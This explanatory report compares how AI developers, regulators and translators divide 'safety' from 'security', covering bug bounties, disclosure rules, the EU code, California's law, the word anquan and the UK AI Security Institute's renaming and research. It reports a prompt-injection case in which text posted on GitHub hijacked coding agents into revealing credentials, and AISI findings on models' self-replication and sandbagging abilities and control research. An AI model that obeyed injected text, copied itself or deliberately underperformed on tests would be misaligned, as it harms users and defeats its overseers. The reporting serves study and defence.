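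| Anthropic | Separate email address; up to $35,000 in a private programme if universal and biological | Not named in the public policy |
| Google | Feedback tool in the product | AI reward programme, up to $15,000 for leaked data in its main products |

One case shows how differently companies can handle the same problem. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes work by security engineer Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins University researchers. They found that attackers could post text on the code-sharing site GitHub to take over AI coding agents from three companies and make them reveal secret credentials. All three companies confirmed the finding.

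Anthropic rated the problem critical, paid $100 and stopped its agent from using one tool. Google paid $1,337 and added protective instructions to its agent's system prompt. GitHub paid $500 and classified the problem as a known limitation of the design. Guan thought the Anthropic and Google fixes did not remove the cause, because the agents still read text from strangers while they had access to powerful tools.

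This happened shortly before Anthropic's May policy, and one case can't show what the companies usually pay. Still, the company that rated the problem critical paid the least, so the rating did not determine the payment.

### Why a jailbreak has no number

The software industry has a well-established system for tracking ordinary vulnerabilities. MITRE, a non-profit, runs a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) with money from the US government. Software companies and other approved organisations assign each vulnerability a number. For example, CVE-2014-0160 is Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private data from the memory of web servers. An administrator could look up the number, see which versions had the flaw, and install one without it.

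Disclosure usually follows these steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the software.
2. The company confirms the flaw and writes a repair.
3. The company publishes an advisory, often with a CVE number, and customers update their software.
4. The researcher publishes the details, either after the repair or when a deadline passes.

The deadline, often 90 days, keeps a company from ignoring the report. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that Anthropic will shorten its deadline in 2027 because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide* explains that the deadline applies to flaws Anthropic reports to other companies, not to flaws outsiders report to Anthropic.

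The system works well when a flaw behaves the same way for everyone and a repair removes it. A model's harmful behaviour often meets neither condition. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) describes the trouble Google's staff had reproducing reports. If a prompt works once in a hundred tries, staff can't easily tell whether the report is wrong or they have been unlucky.

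OpenAI's 50% requirement avoids this problem, because an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. But the requirement also excludes some dangerous attacks. If 100,000 agents visit a web page whose hidden text works one time in ten, the attacker hijacks about 10,000 of them.

Brown and Jaycox also explain why Google left jailbreaks out of its bounty. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, so the harm to others is hard to judge. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to say whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same flaw. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so a company could keep paying for them forever. OpenAI objected on similar grounds in its older rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, which said that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete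 bugs that can be directly fixed".

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which is often part of a useful feature. For example, a chatbot that writes persuasive emails can help a charity or a fraudster. Google can limit how many emails the fraudster sends, but it can't remove the chatbot's ability to write them without also removing it for the charity.

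These difficulties apply more to jailbreaks than to AI flaws in general. In the first year of Google's programme, which excluded jailbreaks, researchers submitted more than 140 reports on the company's generative AI products. About one in six led Google to change something, similar to the rate for its other products.

Prompt injection can fit the CVE numbering system when it exposes a definite flaw in a product. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let attackers extract a company's data with a malicious email. But Kelly reports on the blog of the software vendor Waxell that the attacks Guan found received no CVE numbers or public advisories. Customers running older versions of the tools therefore had no official warning to update.

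The rules on publication differ even more. Google's staff like to say that "we buy bugs, not silence", and Anthropic's public bounty lets researchers publish security flaws once they have agreed the timing with the company. In Anthropic's model safety programme, however, participants need the company's permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic can therefore keep jailbreaks of its own models secret indefinitely, although it will give other companies 30 days before publishing their serious flaws.

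Some of this secrecy is justified. A repaired software flaw is of little use against computers that have the repair, but a jailbreak may work again after small changes, perhaps on another company's model, and these jailbreaks concern biological weapons. Secrecy is harder to justify for an old jailbreak that no longer works anywhere, because it mostly prevents other developers from learning how the jailbreak worked.

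### What the developers' own policies call security

The largest developers also publish frontier safety policies, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. These policies use "security" more consistently than the bounties do, mainly to mean protecting model weights, and use other terms for measures against misuse.

| Policy | Security | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
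| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of February 2026) | Protecting model weights from theft | "Safeguards" against misuse; "alignment" for the model's own behaviour |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (version of April 2025) | "Security controls", such as limits on who can reach the weights | "Safeguards" against malicious users and against a misaligned model |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of September 2025) | "Security mitigations" against theft of the weights | "Deployment mitigations" against misuse, such as filters and training to refuse |

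The companies have a practical reason for this division, because misuse by customers and theft of the weights require different defenses. A filter on the company's servers can stop a customer from getting help with a weapon, but someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter.

Past wording was less consistent. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* referred to "ASL-3 security and safety protections", where ASL stands for "AI Safety Level". "Safety" therefore named both the overall level and one of its two parts, alongside security.

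The names can also be confusing for readers who associate security with hackers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls the filters that block most hacking requests "cyber safeguards". They protect other people's computers from attacks by Anthropic's customers. Security professionals need the same abilities to find and repair flaws, so they can apply for access to a model with fewer safeguards.

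OpenAI sorts its news in much the same way. Its *Security* page labels an article about "frontier safeguards" as "Safety" and one about disrupting a distillation campaign as "Security". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. It takes something valuable from the company even if nobody steals the model's weights.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the same division in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which he named as separate reasons. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The announcement described different work for theft, the model's own behaviour and harmful customers.

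### The European code and a Californian law

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. One of the code's three chapters, "Safety and Security", has separate commitments for safety and security.

Under the code, safety mitigations include filtering training data, monitoring how people use a model and training it to refuse harmful requests. They have to withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model for harmful purposes. Security mitigations protect the model, and the buildings and computers that hold it, from theft and unauthorised access or release. So the code puts resistance to jailbreaks under safety but still requires developers to plan for an adversary.

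If a model is less capable than one anybody can already download, its developer doesn't have to meet the security commitment for it, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the model. The developer still has to meet the safety commitment, but might wrongly conclude that it was exempt from both if it treated safety and security as the same thing.

*For Policy's Sake* says regulators often put safety and security into "one conceptual bucket", and warns that they may treat adversarial testing purely as a security matter when its purpose is to protect people. The code mostly avoids this mistake. The lawyer is less careful in sorting the AI Act, putting the articles on transparency and human oversight under safety and calling the requirements of Article 15 "core AI Security obligations". But Article 15 covers accuracy as well as robustness and cybersecurity. A medical system that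 misreads scans can fail the accuracy requirement without any attacker, and a company that gave the whole article to its security team might not notice.

California took a different approach in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025. The law doesn't define safety or security on their own. It defines a "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state, and which can be any of these:

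- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

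This is close to the broad sense of AI safety, because it includes accidents, misuse and attacks. But theft of the weights counts under the first item only if someone is hurt. If a foreign government secretly copied a model and no one was hurt, most security teams would consider it a disaster, but the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident. The law addresses prevention separately by requiring large developers to publish how they secure the weights of unreleased models.

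The distinction may also affect who pays for harm. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company that released a model with no safeguards could be liable for harm the model caused. If the company had followed best practice and a user broke through its safeguards, a court might decide that the user, not the company, caused the harm. The company could also argue that the industry had no established standard for stopping such attacks. The law is unsettled, but this gives developers a reason to describe a failure as an attack.

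### What happened with medical devices

Qi and colleagues use medical devices to argue that rules should name both safety and security. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already required manufacturers to manage their devices' safety risks, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance asking them to consider cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring them to. Qi and colleagues conclude that these measures were necessary because manufacturers had not previously considered security in their risk assessments.

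The history gives this some support. A manufacturer could analyse how often a worn part might make an insulin pump deliver the wrong dose, without considering whether a stranger could change the dose by radio. Either could kill the patient, so a broad duty to manage risk arguably covered both. The 2014 guidance told manufacturers to include cybersecurity in the risk analysis that the older regulation already required. The FDA could point out a risk that many manufacturers had overlooked without extending the meaning of safety.

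However, the technology had also changed. The older regulation dated from 1996, when few devices connected to a network. In 2008 researchers showed in a laboratory that they could reprogram an implanted heart defibrillator by radio, which made the danger much harder to dismiss. Regulators might have needed new guidance by 2014 however the old rules were worded. The FDA had also already given security some attention, publishing guidance in 2005 on cybersecurity for networked devices that used off-the-shelf software.

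The guidance was not binding, and a law followed eight years later, which suggests that naming security wasn't enough either. The 2022 law requires makers of internet-capable devices to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale and a list of each device's software components. Redefining a word would do little to help a company meet these requirements.

The precedent is therefore moderate evidence that an aim is served less well when a rule doesn't name it. It is stronger evidence that rules should impose specific duties, such as the separate commitments in the European code. AI developers also differ from the device makers of the 1990s in that they already know people will attack their products, and they pay some people to do so.

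## What happens in languages that have one word for both?

English has separate words for safety and security, so a regulator writing in English can give each its own chapter. A single word covers both in Chinese (*anquan*, 安全), Russian (*bezopasnost*), German (*Sicherheit*) and Spanish (*seguridad*). According to *Lost in Translation*, a paper on nuclear vocabulary, four of the six official languages of the United Nations use the same word for both.

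In most conversations this causes no trouble, because a neighbouring word makes the meaning clear. In Chinese, *shipin anquan* is food safety, and *wangluo anquan*, literally "network *anquan*", is cybersecurity. In German, *funktionale Sicherheit* is functional safety and *Informationssicherheit* is information security. These phrases work because people already know what usually goes wrong with food or a network. AI systems can both cause accidents and come under attack, so adding "AI" to *anquan* or *Sicherheit* doesn't show which problem the speaker means.

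### How nuclear specialists mark the difference

People who work with nuclear material have needed the distinction for decades, and they have fixed terms for it:

| Language | Nuclear safety | Nuclear security |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | *he anquan* | *he anbao* |
| Russian | *yadernaya bezopasnost* | *fizicheskaya yadernaya bezopasnost* |
| Spanish | *seguridad nuclear* | *seguridad física nuclear* |
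| German | *nukleare Sicherheit* | *nukleare Sicherung* |
| Japanese | *genshiryoku anzen* | *kaku sekyuriti* |
| French | *sûreté nucléaire* | *sécurité nucléaire* |

To distinguish security from safety, Russian and Spanish speakers add the word "physical" to the word that covers both. "Physical" suits fences and guards better than computer security, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also counts as part of nuclear security. Chinese speakers change the second half of *anquan*, which covers both meanings, to make *anbao*, a word they also use for the guards at a concert. The IAEA uses these Chinese and Russian terms for security in the titles of its guides.

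Japanese has borrowed the English word "security" as *sekyuriti*. A glossary from the peace project Hiroshima for Peace uses it in most of its entries on nuclear security, but uses *anzen hosho*, the usual Japanese term for national security, in the name of the US National Nuclear Security Administration. So Japanese has separate terms for protecting a nuclear plant from thieves and protecting a country from its enemies, while English uses "security" for both.

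Even when a language has a separate term, not everyone uses it. *英语热词*, a vocabulary page on tjxz.cc for Chinese learners of English, has two examples from the Chinese government. In Chinese, the government called the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague a *he anquan* summit rather than a *he anbao* one. It used *he anquan* again in the title of a 2019 white paper, whose English title was "Nuclear Safety in China".

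### Why nuclear negotiators had to spell out the line

Qi and colleagues draw a lesson for AI from 2024 research by their co-author Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, on US deliberations over sharing nuclear safety and security techniques with other countries. American officials often found it more feasible to share safety techniques than security techniques, because security information could reveal weaknesses in their own systems.

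Suppose American engineers have a switch that keeps a warhead from arming if someone drops it. A rival that copies the switch gets safer warheads and learns little about how to attack American ones. But if the engineers explain how the alarms at their weapons stores work, the rival also learns how to avoid setting them off. An American official who offers to talk about "nuclear safety" is offering to discuss the switch. If the interpreter says only *anquan* or *bezopasnost*, the other side may expect to hear about the alarms. The negotiators therefore had to say exactly which techniques they meant.

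In English, the IAEA's nuclear safety and security glossary (2022) defines nuclear safety as maintaining proper operating conditions, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, to protect people and the environment from undue radiation risks. It defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or other intentional unauthorised acts that involve radioactive material or the places that hold it.

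These definitions still overlap. In a note, the IAEA explains that security concerns intentional acts, while safety concerns harm from radiation "whatever the cause", so sabotage that releases radiation falls under both. The IAEA admits there is "not an exact distinction" between the general terms. It also lists "nuclear safety" and "nuclear security" among the phrases that people may misunderstand or mistranslate.

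The National Research Council's *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008), written by American and Chinese scientists, contains about 1,000 terms and drew on 20 years of joint discussions. According to the National Academies, it led to an official glossary that the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom delivered in 2015. These five governments, known as the P5, later produced a new edition (2022) with a chapter on "Nuclear Safety and Security".

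Even so, Zhu (2025) considered how to translate another term into Chinese in *A Preliminary Discussion of Chinese Translations of "Nuclear Failsafe"*. "Failsafe" there refers to reducing the risk that someone uses a nuclear weapon without authority, inadvertently or by mistake. The term therefore covers both a rogue officer and a faulty warning, and a Chinese word that covered only one would lose part of the meaning.

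*Lost in Translation* reports that international meetings on nuclear security often "grind to a halt" while participants struggle with the concept itself. The glossaries show that governments thought the problem deserved years of work, but they don't show how many misunderstandings that work prevented.

Qi and colleagues worry that the United States might seek an international agreement on "AI safety" and mean security as well, which might surprise countries used to separate talks on nuclear safety and nuclear security. The opposite mistake is also possible. A Chinese negotiator who has read only *anquan* in the draft may assume that it covers attacks, and be surprised when the Americans refuse to discuss how they protect their models' weights.

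### A Chinese framework and its English title

In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee issued a document whose official English title is *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls this committee China's most influential AI standards body. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a European standards project's copy of the text, gives the committee's name as National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. The English wording in the table comes from that copy and from TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*:

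| Where it appears | Chinese | Word for word | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 人工智能安全治理框架 | AI *anquan* governance framework | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Committee's name | 网络安全 | network *anquan* | Cybersecurity |
| First principle | 安全观 | *anquan* outlook | a "vision" of "security" |
| First principle | 发展和安全并重 | equal weight on development and *anquan* | "equal emphasis on development and security" |
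| Aim | 人工智能安全风险 | AI *anquan* risks | "AI safety risks" |

In the English translation, a cybersecurity committee issues a safety framework that starts with a principle about security. The Chinese text uses the same word in all five places, so nothing looks odd. The translators had to choose an English word each time, and their choices make sense. The first principle calls for security that is "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable", a phrase Chinese diplomats use about relations between states, and "safety" would suggest preventing accidents instead.

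The translation of the title is less certain. The framework's "safety risks" include bias and unreliable answers, but also theft of a model's parameters and attacks on its inputs, which English-speaking engineers would usually call security problems. "AI Security Governance Framework" would have been a defensible translation, and it would have attracted different readers.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, China's national computer emergency response centre, a cybersecurity body, organised the drafting under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. People who know only the English title might expect the drafters to be specialists in misalignment because it uses the word "Safety".

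Translators outside the government don't always agree on a word either. English sources describe the Chinese generative AI standards that took effect in November 2025 in at least three ways. *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a draft of one of them as "safety and security rules". The newsletter *AI Safety in China #21* calls them standards on "AI security", although its own title uses "safety". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes them as standards in the name of "AI safety".

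### One clause, two readings

Much can depend on whether a translator chooses "safety" or "security". In July 2024, the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party held their Third Plenum, a meeting about every five years that sets economic and social policy. Their decision included the clause 建立人工智能安全监管制度, or "establish an AI *anquan* supervision system".

- **With "safety":** China will check that AI systems don't cause serious harm, perhaps by testing them before release.
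- **With "security":** China will protect its AI systems from hackers, or protect the state from threats that involve AI.

The party's official English version uses "safety". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, looks for the meaning in the surrounding text. The clause is in a large section on national security risks, in a part about "public security governance". The list there includes food and drug safety, then "biosafety and biosecurity", and a call for stronger cybersecurity just before the clause on AI. The Chinese text uses *anquan* in all these terms, and the official translators used both English words for the biological one.

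Sheehan concludes that the party meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, and not the political content of chatbots' answers, which the decision mentions elsewhere. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the party meant accidents or attacks, since the neighbouring items include both.

Another party saying is harder to translate with "safety". Sheehan renders it as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", an argument for catching up with the United States. With "safety" instead, it would seem to claim that slower AI development causes more accidents, which is nearly the reverse of what many AI safety researchers believe. Sheehan writes "safety/security" wherever the meaning is unclear from context, which is clumsy but lets English readers see the ambiguity.

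In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took the pledge as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers largely agree on safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project thinks he reads too much foreign meaning into the word, because *anquan* in Chinese AI policy also covers the political security of the Communist Party.

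Its best evidence comes from the standards that took effect in 2025, which require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly and guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, come first on the list. China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes, and two of them named none.

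This shows that *anquan* can include censorship, but it is weaker evidence about the pledge. Although ten of the 17 companies contributed to the standards, a company can satisfy a censor and separately promise to test its models for catastrophic risks, and both would be about *anquan*.

### France's two words and its AI institute

French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but they don't match the English pair reliably. Nuclear specialists use *sûreté* for safety and *sécurité* for security. In aviation the meanings are reversed, so the French title of ICAO's Annex 17, on security, is *Sûreté*.

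French writers on AI don't agree on which word to use for "safety". The founders of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA call it the French Center for AI Safety in English, and explain in a footnote to *Announcing CeSIA* that "safety" is usually *sécurité* and "security" is *sûreté*. But *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, by the French think tank Institut Montaigne, calls other countries' AI safety institutes *Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA*.

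The French government announced its own institute, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), on 31 January 2025, according to InDiplomacy. By the footnote's rule, its English name should end in "Safety". However, SCAI's *Agnes Delaborde* (2025), a speaker's biography for a Singapore conference, uses "National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security". Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes it as an institute for assessing the security of AI, which merges evaluation and security into one task.

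INESIA's work doesn't show whether "sécurité" in its name should be translated as "Safety" or "Security". LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory and a member of INESIA, lists INESIA's missions as evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models and supporting regulation. Reliability is closer to safety, and LNE also describes France as joining the network of AI Safety Institutes. But one of the two bodies that lead INESIA is the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which makes "Security" a natural choice. The French name came two weeks before the United Kingdom changed "Safety" to "Security" in its own institute's name, so it can't have been a response to that change.

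### Does the single word cause the misunderstanding?

Having one word for both is not the main problem, because people with two words still disagree about what they mean. English speakers put misuse under safety in one document and under security in another. French has two words, but their meanings swap between power stations and airports. Even Sheehan, who handles *anquan* carefully, writes about "safety technologies" that a country would want its rival to have, and in the next sentence gives the example of American "security technologies" for preventing accidental nuclear detonations, which the IAEA's definitions would put under safety.

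The Third Plenum clause also remained unclear after the party's translators chose "safety". An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An article in the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, discussed the risks of large models and called for research on "frontier safety technology". Sheehan still couldn't tell which risks the leaders had in mind, because they hadn't said. Having separate Chinese words for safety and security would not have resolved this.

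When a language has one word for both, readers of an English translation can't see where the translator had to choose between "safety" and "security". An English reader who finds "safety" in a Chinese policy may reasonably think the drafters considered "security" and rejected it, when they wrote *anquan*, which can mean either. Adding the Chinese word in brackets would prevent that mistake, though the reader would still have to work out which harms the policy covers.

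Translation into Chinese can hide a deliberate choice between "safety" and "security". "AI Safety Institute" and "AI Security Institute" have the same natural translation, 人工智能安全研究所, so a Chinese journalist reporting the British institute's change of name in 2025 had to quote the English words or explain the difference.

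## Why did the UK rename its AI Safety Institute, and did its work change?

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and kept its initials, AISI. Kyle said it would study how AI could help people make weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit crimes, and would stay out of questions about bias and freedom of speech. He also said its work "won't change".

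These statements aren't quite consistent, because bias was on the list of subjects the government gave the institute in November 2023. But most of the other subjects on that list are still part of AISI's work, including loss of control, which can happen without any hostile state or criminal.

### The government's reasons

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release from the day of the speech, said the institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

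In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle added that the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He cited no survey, so this claim is hard to judge. He also argued that AISI's staff were scientists, not politicians, and weren't deciding what counted as bias or discrimination.

That argument is weaker than it sounds, because scientists can measure whether a model rates equally qualified men and women differently and leave ministers to decide which differences are unfair. They do much the same with weapons, measuring how much a model would help a poisoner while ministers decide how much help is too much.

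Kyle's other reason was that reducing AI's risks would help the economy grow, because businesses would use AI only if they could trust it. He assured companies that AISI's tests were not a barrier to selling their products. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services.

In the press release, protecting national security and protecting citizens from crime "will become founding principles" of the UK's approach to AI. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote that they "will continue to be a driving principle" and that the new name "better reflects" the priorities the institute's staff had always had. The statement therefore presents the change as a correction to the name, rather than the new direction announced in the press release. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth,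 also described it that way, saying that the institute's focus had been on security "from the start".

The statement also explained who would deal with bias. Kyle's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was funding work on it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and had separate work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are trustworthy. Kyle (2025) gave the same explanation that day in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. The government presented the change as a way the department divided the work, and did not claim that bias was harmless.

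### Which kind of security?

The "security" in the new name refers to national security. In each of the government's four examples, a person uses AI to harm someone else, and none involves an attack on an AI system.

In 2023, the government defined AI safety to cover weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and "AI security" to mean only the security of AI systems. Under those definitions, Kyle's new name for the institute described only the smaller part of its work.

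He did mention system security, telling the Munich audience that attackers could get past the safeguards of every model the institute had tested. The institute would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). But the NCSC is the UK's technical authority for cyber security, including the security of AI, so a company that wants to protect its chatbot from hackers would more naturally go to the NCSC for advice than to the AI Security Institute.

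Kyle used "security" even more broadly when he discussed AI agents in a speech. Citing the *International AI Safety Report*, he said risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic" and said it "must be avoided at all costs". He repeated the point about the models in the statement to Parliament and the letter to Onwurah.

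Kyle seems to have used "security" to mean something close to protecting the country from serious harm, whatever the cause. A software engineer would understand the word differently, as would many AI researchers.

The national framing also affected what Kyle promised to publish. He told AISI to test models from any country, whether or not their developers had released the weights. He said the government couldn't discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. In 2023 the UK government had promised to make the institute's work "available to the world", except for results that would be unsafe to share. AISI has still continued to publish a good deal, including detailed results for named American models.

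### What happened to the four areas of 2023

The table compares the institute's original areas for testing with Kyle's announcement and with what AISI has done since.

| Area in November 2023 | In February 2025 | AISI's work since |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime and weapons | Kept and put first, with fraud and child abuse images named as well | Tests of hacking and scientific abilities; a criminal misuse team |
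| Societal impacts, including bias, privacy, persuasion and effects on democracy | No focus on bias or freedom of speech; little about the rest | Research on persuasion, flattery by chatbots and how society can adapt |
| System safety and security, mainly how well safeguards work | Kept, with a warning that current safeguards were not good enough | Attacks on safeguards and research on better ones |
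| Loss of control | Kept | Research on alignment, control and self-copying; grants for outside researchers |

According to a summary by the technology trade body techUK (2025), the AI Security Institute's May 2025 research agenda covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The first three are about people who misuse AI, while the other three include harm that can occur without anyone misusing it. Societal resilience, for example, concerns risks that emerge when many people and businesses use AI at once.

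In 2023 the government also suggested that AISI might build tools to find bias in training data, and study how to keep personalised assistants from showing people only what they already agree with. None of the six current areas is named for bias, discrimination or privacy. A project on discrimination could perhaps fit under societal resilience, but a researcher proposing one would have to explain why it didn't conflict with the minister's announcement.

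Freedom of speech, however, wasn't one of the four areas in 2023, and the closest item was disinformation. Kyle therefore promised to avoid a subject the institute had not planned to work on, at least under that name. News reports sometimes made the cuts sound larger. UKTN (2025) included copyright among the subjects AISI had given up, although it was not one of the 2023 areas and Kyle hadn't mentioned it. UKTN also reported an objection from the fact-checking charity Full Fact, one of several critics who saw the new name as a change in the government's priorities.

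Kyle's claim that the work wouldn't change was mostly accurate. It was wrong about bias, which had been a planned subject, and it left out the new work on crime he announced in the same speech. It would have been more accurate to say that AISI would keep three of its four areas, narrow the fourth and add a team.

### The criminal misuse team

The institute's 2023 plan already mentioned "cyber-criminality", but the new team was to work with the Home Office on a wider range of offences. Kyle emphasised images of child sexual abuse. He said reports of AI-generated abuse material found online by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year. The government planned to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised to produce such images, and the team would look for ways to stop abusers from using AI.

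Kyle said in February that he was launching the team, but UKTN reported in July that AISI was still advertising for someone to lead the work. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* also advertised a job on the team. It lists cybercrime and impersonation scams among the ways criminals already use AI, and warns that AI may make criminals faster and harder to detect.

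Criminal misuse is the clearest addition to AISI's remit, but it is hard to tell how large that work became. In mid-2026, AISI's website listed seven examples of its research areas, and criminal misuse wasn't one of them. That doesn't show that the criminal misuse team is unimportant, because the list also left out dual-use science, which AISI certainly studies.

### Research on misaligned models

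The AI Security Institute has put much more visible effort into misalignment. Its alignment team said in a post about the 2025 research agenda that it worked on AI systems that pursue a course of action on their own, could cause extreme harm and are "not under human control". The team thought no known technical method would remain reliable once AI systems passed human-level general intelligence.

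Its plan for finding better methods had several steps:

1. Take a promising method for keeping AI systems aligned.
2. Sketch a safety case for a system that uses the method.
3. Look for the gaps, where the safety case needs something nobody has yet shown.
4. Turn each gap into a well-defined problem in an established field, such as theoretical computer science.
5. Find researchers in that field who can work on it.

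Suppose a developer wants one AI system to check another's work. The safety case might depend on the checker detecting dishonest answers even when it is less capable than the system it checks. A computer scientist can study that as a question about what a weak verifier can confirm, without expertise in language models.

AISI then raised money for this kind of research through a grant programme called the Alignment Project. In February 2026 it announced the first 60 projects and said new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million. The UK government had opened a smaller £5 million Challenge Fund in March 2025, the first under the institute's new name. Ministers presented it as funding for research critical to national security, but it was also open to work on "protecting critical systems from failure", which can happen without an attacker.

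The £27 million includes contributions from partners, so it doesn't measure the government's own spending on alignment. It is still strong evidence that loss of control remained a serious part of the institute's work, because an institute focused only on crime and hostile states would have little reason to organise one of the larger grant programmes on misalignment.

AISI also tests whether current models have the abilities they would need to escape control. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Some models could also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, when testers told them to. AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or sandbag.

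Those results measure ability and don't show that a model would try to escape. They matter because safeguards that rely on models being unable to copy themselves become less useful as the success rate rises. Sandbagging could also make the tests unreliable, since a model that hides an ability looks safer than it is.

### Persuasion and society

AISI's research on persuasion is the clearest sign that it did not abandon work on societal impacts. In December 2025 *Science* published a study of political persuasion by Kobi Hackenburg of AISI and colleagues at several universities. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK took part, and many discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

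The researchers in the study measured how far a conversation with a model changed people's opinions and how many of the model's claims were true. They didn't decide which opinions people should be free to express. AISI can therefore research political speech under a remit that excludes "freedom of speech", but the subjects are so close that the exclusion gives outsiders a poor idea of what AISI studies.

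AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* connected the growing persuasiveness of models with the rising number of people using AI to research political issues. In 2026 the institute also published work on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, and agreed to study societal resilience with Microsoft. The sycophancy research suggests that the institute's work is not limited to national security.

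### Tests of hacking ability

The institute's list included cyber-attacks under both names, and its results on them have probably drawn the most attention. It tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that models can attack without harming anyone. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range in every completed run, with no human help.

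Models improved quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, which imitated a small and weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ones in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, but the later GPT-6.2 Astra completed it, at a typical cost of $168 per successful run.

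*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Twelve runs is a small sample, and a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them. But this uncertainty would matter little to a company under attack, because an attacker who fails can pay another $168 and try again.

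The conditions also made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The results therefore show what the models can do without safeguards, and a customer using the public versions would face more obstacles. The NCSC still responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

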